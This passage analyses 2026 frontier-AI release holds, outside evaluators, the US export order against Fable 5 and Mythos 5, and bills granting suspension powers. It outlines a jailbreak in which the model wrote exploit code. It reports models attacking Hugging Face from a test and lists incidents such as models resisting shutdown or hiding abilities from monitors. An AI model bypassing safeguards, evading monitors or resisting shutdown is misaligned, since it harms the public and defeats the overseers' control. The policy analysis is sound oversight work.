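Amodei announced two other measures in the same essay, and press reports sometimes confused them with the hold. One delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The other is a waiting period before a newly trained model may help develop later ones.

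| Measure | What Anthropic has stopped | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic judges that it has become better at flagging misuse |
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next model | January 2027 at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research on future models, except safety research | 14 days pass |

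Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Because that model does not exist yet, the delay does not concern an unresolved doubt about an existing model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The release hold and the pretraining delay can end independently, so Anthropic could release a finished model in December while pretraining of the next one waits, or start pretraining in January while finished models remain on hold.

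Of the three, only the waiting period ends automatically. It gives staff two weeks to study a model, which is long enough for the evaluator's five-day test in the hypothetical case, but it expires even if they have found something they cannot explain. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer waiting period.

Amodei described the postponed launches as "costly delays," according to Scripps News, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were still on sale, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the measures to do much damage.

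Anthropic's policy did not clearly require any of this. Its first commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has a lead, which it would have struggled to show with competitors so close. In November, Anthropic therefore acted more strictly than it had promised in writing, and it could resume releases without breaking those promises.

### Can anyone outside check the hold?

People outside Anthropic can verify whether it has put a new frontier model on sale. They cannot see whether a finished model is waiting, whether employees or selected customers are already using it, or whether Anthropic's detection of misuse is improving. The pretraining delay is even harder to check because training takes place out of public view. Nolan reports that, over the weekend before the announcement, rumours spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic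 did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, but readers could not verify that either.

Anthropic also decides when the hold ends, while under pressure from competitors and new shareholders. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognize that point and then stop.

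California's SB 53 may not help much, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate framework to comply with it. Zvi takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real." Ending the November hold early would not clearly violate that framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's main answer to the problem of verification is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei committed to this in September 2026, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal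 systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, before it had this access, it relied on internal documents that the company shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

They cannot look at customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The restriction on customer data matters for the November hold, because much of the evidence on whether Anthropic is flagging misuse is in customers' requests to its models. METR could still examine the results of tests in which staff pose as attackers. Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has already proved incomplete, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

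Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

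METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. The terms could have been more restrictive, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, although its criteria exclude anyone who holds its shares.

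Anthropic's employees are a further check. The company must give at least 200 of them an unredacted copy of each risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over such concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

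Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Reuters report mentions any power for METR to block a release or extend a hold. Unlike a bank regulator, which can order a bank to change course, METR can only persuade Anthropic or warn the public. In the invented case, the company could still launch on Thursday even if an embedded evaluator learned of the five time-outs on Monday.

The formal reviews of risk reports have the same weakness. Anthropic must get a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive after the decision has been made, though Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and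 the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic could make the November hold easier to verify without giving up the final decision. It could publish its target misuse-detection score, give METR enough access to confirm the result, and promise not to resume general releases until METR publishes its finding.

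## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted access to frontier models, although Congress had passed no law letting it approve or refuse their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Later that month White House officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first, and OpenAI agreed. At the time, officials were still designing a voluntary review of models before release.

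### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump set up the review on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to write a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

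A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

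The order doesn't name a single body to do the testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the review might build on the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. CAISI's tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, but the order's benchmark covers only cyberattacks.

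A developer that takes part doesn't have to wait for a favourable result. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In the invented case, government testers could have had the model for a month, long enough for the evaluator's five-day test, but the company could still launch if they were unsure on Thursday. This is report-based escalation, except that officials could test the model themselves and would have more than three days to do so.

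The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but sees it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, and called such oversight "government overreach" in a social media post that King & Spalding quotes. However, the order left every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export-control law, and did so ten days later.

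Officials finished the review framework by 1 August, after both June restrictions had ended. The White House did not publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it, citing people who were briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that the public would use, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems they found.

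The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published. Review before release matters most for these models because a developer cannot withdraw them, but the exclusion is easier to defend while the most capable models are closed.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

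According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The letter barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export-control law can apply within the United States because it can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export. A US official confirmed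 to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

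Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They govern who receives a technology, while the Amazon report concerned a weakness in the safeguards that any user could exploit. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order without fixing the weakness, and American criminals could still have used it.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

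Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply. Still, the comparison with other models is the right one, because it shows how much an attacker would gain from the jailbreak. The government could have replied that three days after launch, nobody knew how much further the technique might go. That would have been an unresolved concern like the evaluator's in the invented case, except that the model was already in use.

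### What brought the models back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations. It was the less protected version, but it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

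By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and said it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI, the government's own tester, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong," including the one that had prompted the order.

The government obtained more than the new classifier. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list includes earlier government access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These may be useful, but most would not make the Amazon technique harder to use.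 An official who can keep a product off the market can ask for concessions unrelated to the original concern, and without published reasons outsiders cannot tell which concession ended the hold.

Anthropic argued that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would score each jailbreak on four points:

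- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it needed little more than an ordinary request to fix code. The scale would not settle every dispute, but using it here would have required both sides to say which point they disagreed about.

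### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman reportedly said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

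Two days later OpenAI opened the preview and described the arrangement differently, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If officials had to approve each customer, they could keep one out by not responding, which they could not do if OpenAI merely told them the names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes about 20 "government-approved organizations," which is closer to Altman's version.

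The government does not appear to have published any finding about GPT-5.6. OpenAI found that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have staged the launch to some extent anyway, but it objected to the government's process as a "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

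McNeal (2026) noted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after 13 days. Neither side appears to have announced a test result that ended the restriction.

The preview limited which customers could use GPT-5.6 but not what OpenAI did with it internally, so a longer preview would not have kept GPT-5.6 Sol out of the July attack on Hugging Face.

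### How far each measure could block a model

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Order under export controls | Request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Finding | A national security concern, apparently about a jailbreak | A security concern, with no known formal finding |
| Who made it | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Published? | Apparently not | Apparently not |
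| Appeal | No clear route | No decision to appeal, but OpenAI could refuse |
| What ended it | A new classifier, CAISI's tests and Anthropic's commitments | No published evidence |

The order was fail-closed, meaning that once Anthropic received it, foreigners could not lawfully use the models until the department reversed its decision, however long that took. Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on civilian export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated.

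OpenAI could legally have refused the request, and no deadline or licence prevented it from doing so. But when Altman spoke to his staff, Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days, and the request carried more weight because the government had just shown what it could do without a company's consent. OpenAI said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks," which suggests it thought refusing might lead to a longer delay.

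The voluntary review does the least to block a release, since a company can decline to take part or release its model when the 30 days are over. How much it constrains a company also depends on what officials might do if the company ignores them. The executive order created no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that cooperates fully has no guarantee against an export order the day after launch. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

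### Secrecy and speed

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the review framework. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that early access to models gives officials the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access, and that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for security reasons.

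Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House's August meeting had agreed to the framework, but its thresholds and list of trusted partners remained secret. Semafor pointed out that a company the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

The June order strengthens the complaint. If Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, yet it stayed on sale. The government may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently, such as intelligence about a particular attacker. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could work out what would trigger the next order.

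The case for discretion is that attackers can copy a jailbreak in hours. The EU gives a company ten working days to reply, except in urgent cases, and that period would have run to 26 June. If the technique had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it throughout that time. They might also have learned how it worked from a detailed public explanation.

That justifies acting on Friday evening without a hearing, but not keeping the controls in place for 18 days without publishing reasons. Secrecy about the technique protected little, because Anthropic outlined it on the first night. The department could have issued the same order for, say, five days, and renewed it only after giving Anthropic written reasons and the evidence behind them. It could have published a summary once the new classifier was in place. The department could then have acted just as quickly, and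 Anthropic would have had something specific to contest. Bills in Congress have since proposed statutory procedures for such orders.

### The White House accord of 29 September

In September the administration turned to what Trump called "self-policing." On September 29 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

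Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. They will monitor their models during training and use, and try to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and see that problems are fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring. An independent board committee will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

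None of these layers clearly blocks a release. The auditor assesses the controls but has no stated power to stop a launch, and the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The board committee comes closest, because a company could read the committee's duty to see problems fixed as requiring fixes before release, but the company could also launch first and fix them later. Even before the accord, OpenAI's board committee could halt a release.

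Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and not legally binding. The accord states only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time," as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to agree on when to hold back a model. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

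In the invented case, the internal team might learn of the evaluator's five time-outs on Monday, and the board committee some time later. If the company launched on Thursday, before the committee met, it could still claim to have kept to the accord.

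## Bills before the US Congress that would let the government stop a release

In June 2026 the US government restricted frontier models by using export controls beyond their usual purpose and by making a voluntary request to a company. Several bills and drafts in Congress would create a power specifically for restricting such models. Most would let an official or a judge suspend a model after finding a grave danger, but the developer could release it until then. Of the five proposals compared below, only S. 2938 would block a release by default, and a developer could lift that block by taking part in government tests, regardless of the results. None of the five had become law by early December 2026.

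### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with him.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organization, a private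 evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

The evaluator sees the developer's unredacted records and, at least every six months, reports on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a term defined almost as it is in California's SB 53. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

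Under Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

### From the evaluator's finding to a court

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case works for one of these licensed organizations, and on Monday at 10 a.m. the organization determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The deadline is Thursday at 10 a.m., when the model is due to launch.

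The bill doesn't restrict the model during those 72 hours. The developer can keep using it internally and preparing the release, and a model already on sale can stay on sale. The bill also sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer the referral, and the developer can launch while he is still reviewing it.

To stop the model quickly, the Secretary would issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. He must normally first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. He can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels, so the Secretary could limit access to vetted security firms. Violating the order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a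 person who violates it wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

Counting from the day the developer receives the order, the main deadlines are:

- **Day 10:** the developer's last chance to ask for an expedited hearing.
- **Day 40:** the latest date for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10.
- **Day 45:** the provisional order lapses, unless it has already ended.
- **Day 135:** a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it.

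At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information he relied on and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he also decides the case, and he can have one of his own officials conduct the hearing. The developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. A company could therefore be off the market for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

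A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time if he makes a new finding based on the current facts. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The district court must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the district court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

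The Secretary can't issue a final order until he has decided any hearing request. The provisional order blocks the model in the meantime, but if he doesn't decide in time, it still lapses by day 45, and he can't issue another one on the same facts. This protects developers from an indefinite suspension, but an understaffed department could let a dangerous model back onto the market by missing the deadline.

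In the June dispute over Fable 5, the procedure would have required the Commerce Department to tell Anthropic which facts created the danger and what would end the order, and to send Congress a copy within three days. When the department lifted the order, it would have had to publish its reasons, with redactions. As soon as its new classifier worked, Anthropic could have applied to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had 14 days to answer.

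The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies only to action on that ground, so an official who thought a jailbreak was worrying but far from catastrophic could argue that export controls were still available. On that reading, the government would face stricter rules when the danger was greater.

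### When a concern is serious but not imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the disaster can be years away. A model on sale today that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon might qualify, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. Because the section is about emergencies, a court might prefer the more ordinary meaning of "imminent," which requires the harm itself to be close.

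The choice between the literal and ordinary readings matters when a concern is unresolved. Two successful break-ins and five time-outs might support a provisional order on the literal reading, if the Secretary thought they showed a material risk of mass harm, but they almost certainly would not on the ordinary reading.

A concern that isn't imminent goes through a slower process. An evaluator that concludes its earlier favourable assessment no longer holds must send a supplemental report to the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator has another seven to say whether that is enough. The developer must give the department its response and the evaluator's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report. In the invented case, the supplemental report could arrive four days after the launch,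 and the developer's response could reach the government 25 days after the launch.

The developer can sell the model throughout. It must answer the evaluator truthfully, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to make the recommended fixes. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could order an extra assessment but not a delay.

Two other provisions of the FRONTIER Act might still produce a hold. The US attorney general could seek an injunction to make a developer follow its own framework, a remedy SB 53 does not provide. If the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model while an evaluator's doubt was open, a court could enforce that promise before the launch. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for these frameworks, and could try to make every large developer include such a promise. That would bring the Act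 close to a fail-closed rule without amending it. But the sponsors call this rulemaking authority "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and a developer would probably argue that the requirement exceeded it.

The licensing system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. If officials used all the time the bill allows, there might be nobody to carry out the 72-hour referral duty for the first 18 months. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders has no such delay.

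### S. 2938: no release without taking part in tests

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced models to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the threshold for an advanced model as 10^26 operations, which only Congress could change.

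This is a fail-closed rule. The model would stay on hold until the developer had shown that it complied, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. If the department did nothing, the hold would continue, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse and the model could be released.

To comply, however, a developer would only have to take part in the programme and supply the requested materials. The department would test the model for risks such as loss of control, deception and use as a weapon, and give the developer a formal report, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a model that does badly. In the invented case, a company that had joined the programme and answered every request could launch on Thursday, even if the government's testers shared the evaluator's doubt.

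The bill also does not define what counts as sufficient participation by a developer. If participation means finishing the tests, a slow department could hold up a release for months, and the bill sets no deadline for the department and provides no special route of appeal. If it means enrolling and handing over the weights, the hold could end within days. The bill covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not affect internal deployment. It would cover published weights, which the White House's voluntary review framework excludes.

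Hawley and Blumenthal present the programme in S. 2938 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The bill might therefore lead to a rule that blocks unsafe models, though it does not itself set one.

### Anthropic's draft: only a judge could suspend a model

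Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and which resembles the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Evaluators on a Commerce Department register would assess developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list of causes is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

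The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who decides whether to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce officials could not suspend a model themselves, even if they were convinced that it posed an imminent risk. They would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and the model would stay available while the case was argued. No other agency or officer could halt it.

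A judge is harder for a company to lobby than a cabinet secretary, and less likely to use a suspension to extract concessions unrelated to the danger. Going to court might add little delay, because federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day when the evidence is strong. But a judge would need to understand a technical dispute very quickly, and a department that received the evaluator's report on Thursday morning could hardly get an order before the launch.

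The standard of proof would probably matter more than the delay. A judge would be unlikely to accept the verbal evidence that Anthropic says it received in June as proof of imminent mass harm, so Fable 5 would most likely have stayed on the market. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the thresholds are high and that a company the law would regulate wrote them. Both are fair reasons for caution, though the FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose almost the same numbers.

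### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it.

The Secretary could do so only after deciding that an incident had already occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

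- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these require no injury or damage, so the Secretary could act on an event far smaller than the catastrophe described in the FRONTIER Act. But he could not act on a prediction, and neither the evaluator's doubt about an unreleased model nor a break-in during her tests would give him any power.

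The Secretary's order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while he did. If he didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order being issued.

The bill might not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. That attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to operators that offer their systems to others. An operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt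 a new model until at least the calendar year after its launch, although the Homeland Security Department could adjust the definition by regulation.

Congress could pass both House bills, since one deals with predicted dangers and the other with incidents, but it would have to reconcile them first. The FRONTIER Act would rule out any other federal power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless the law creating that power referred to the Act's Section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do.

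### The Senate negotiations

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would put more of the burden on developers. In September, CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power officials would have.

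Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. These powers could help with an unresolved concern, because officials could ask about the five time-outs without first proving that the model was dangerous. They would amount to a hold only if the developer had to satisfy officials before release, and neither report suggests that the senators had agreed to require that.

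The table compares the five proposals as they would apply to a model awaiting release.

| | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Any planned release above the computing threshold | Imminent risk from a short list | An incident outside testing | A model deemed unsafe |
| Decider | Commerce Secretary | Energy Department, on compliance only | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Homeland Security Secretary | Government, with a role for the courts |
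| Standard | Preliminary determination, then written finding | Taking part and supplying materials | Over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Incident has occurred | Not settled |
| Default while undecided | Release allowed | Release blocked | Release allowed | Release allowed | Not settled |
| Time limit on a block | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | None reported | None | Not settled |
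| Appeal | Hearing by the Secretary, then federal courts | No special route | Not reported | Petition to the Secretary, then D.C. Circuit | Federal court |

Some members of Congress want a much stricter default. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would block models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little human help, until federal safeguards are in place. Under both bills, the models would stay off the market by default, and Congress could prolong the block by failing to create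 the agency or the safeguards.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals, in June 2026. The company says its draft bill is in line with the framework. But its public positions since then have not all used the same threshold for government action.

On 15 October Anthropic wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had convened a panel of experts on AI safety rules. According to CNA, the letter proposed letting the government go to court to keep a model off the market if a review had found a "serious risk." Like Anthropic's federal draft, this proposal leaves the decision to a judge, but it drops the word "imminent," and the sentence quoted in the press mentions no number of deaths. A serious finding about an unreleased model might meet this test but would probably fail the federal one. The difference may be because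 a bill needs a more precise definition than a letter. If Anthropic wants the letter's standard, however, its federal draft is too narrow.

In the letter, Anthropic also opposed requirements to build kill switches for whole models. It prefers to disable a particular agent or cut off a particular customer, which it considers more effective. Its position partly overlaps with Lieu's bill, which would require orders to be proportionate and lists suspending a single account among the possible measures. But targeted measures work only when the developer knows which agent or customer is the problem, so they would not help with a concern about what the model can do regardless of who uses it.

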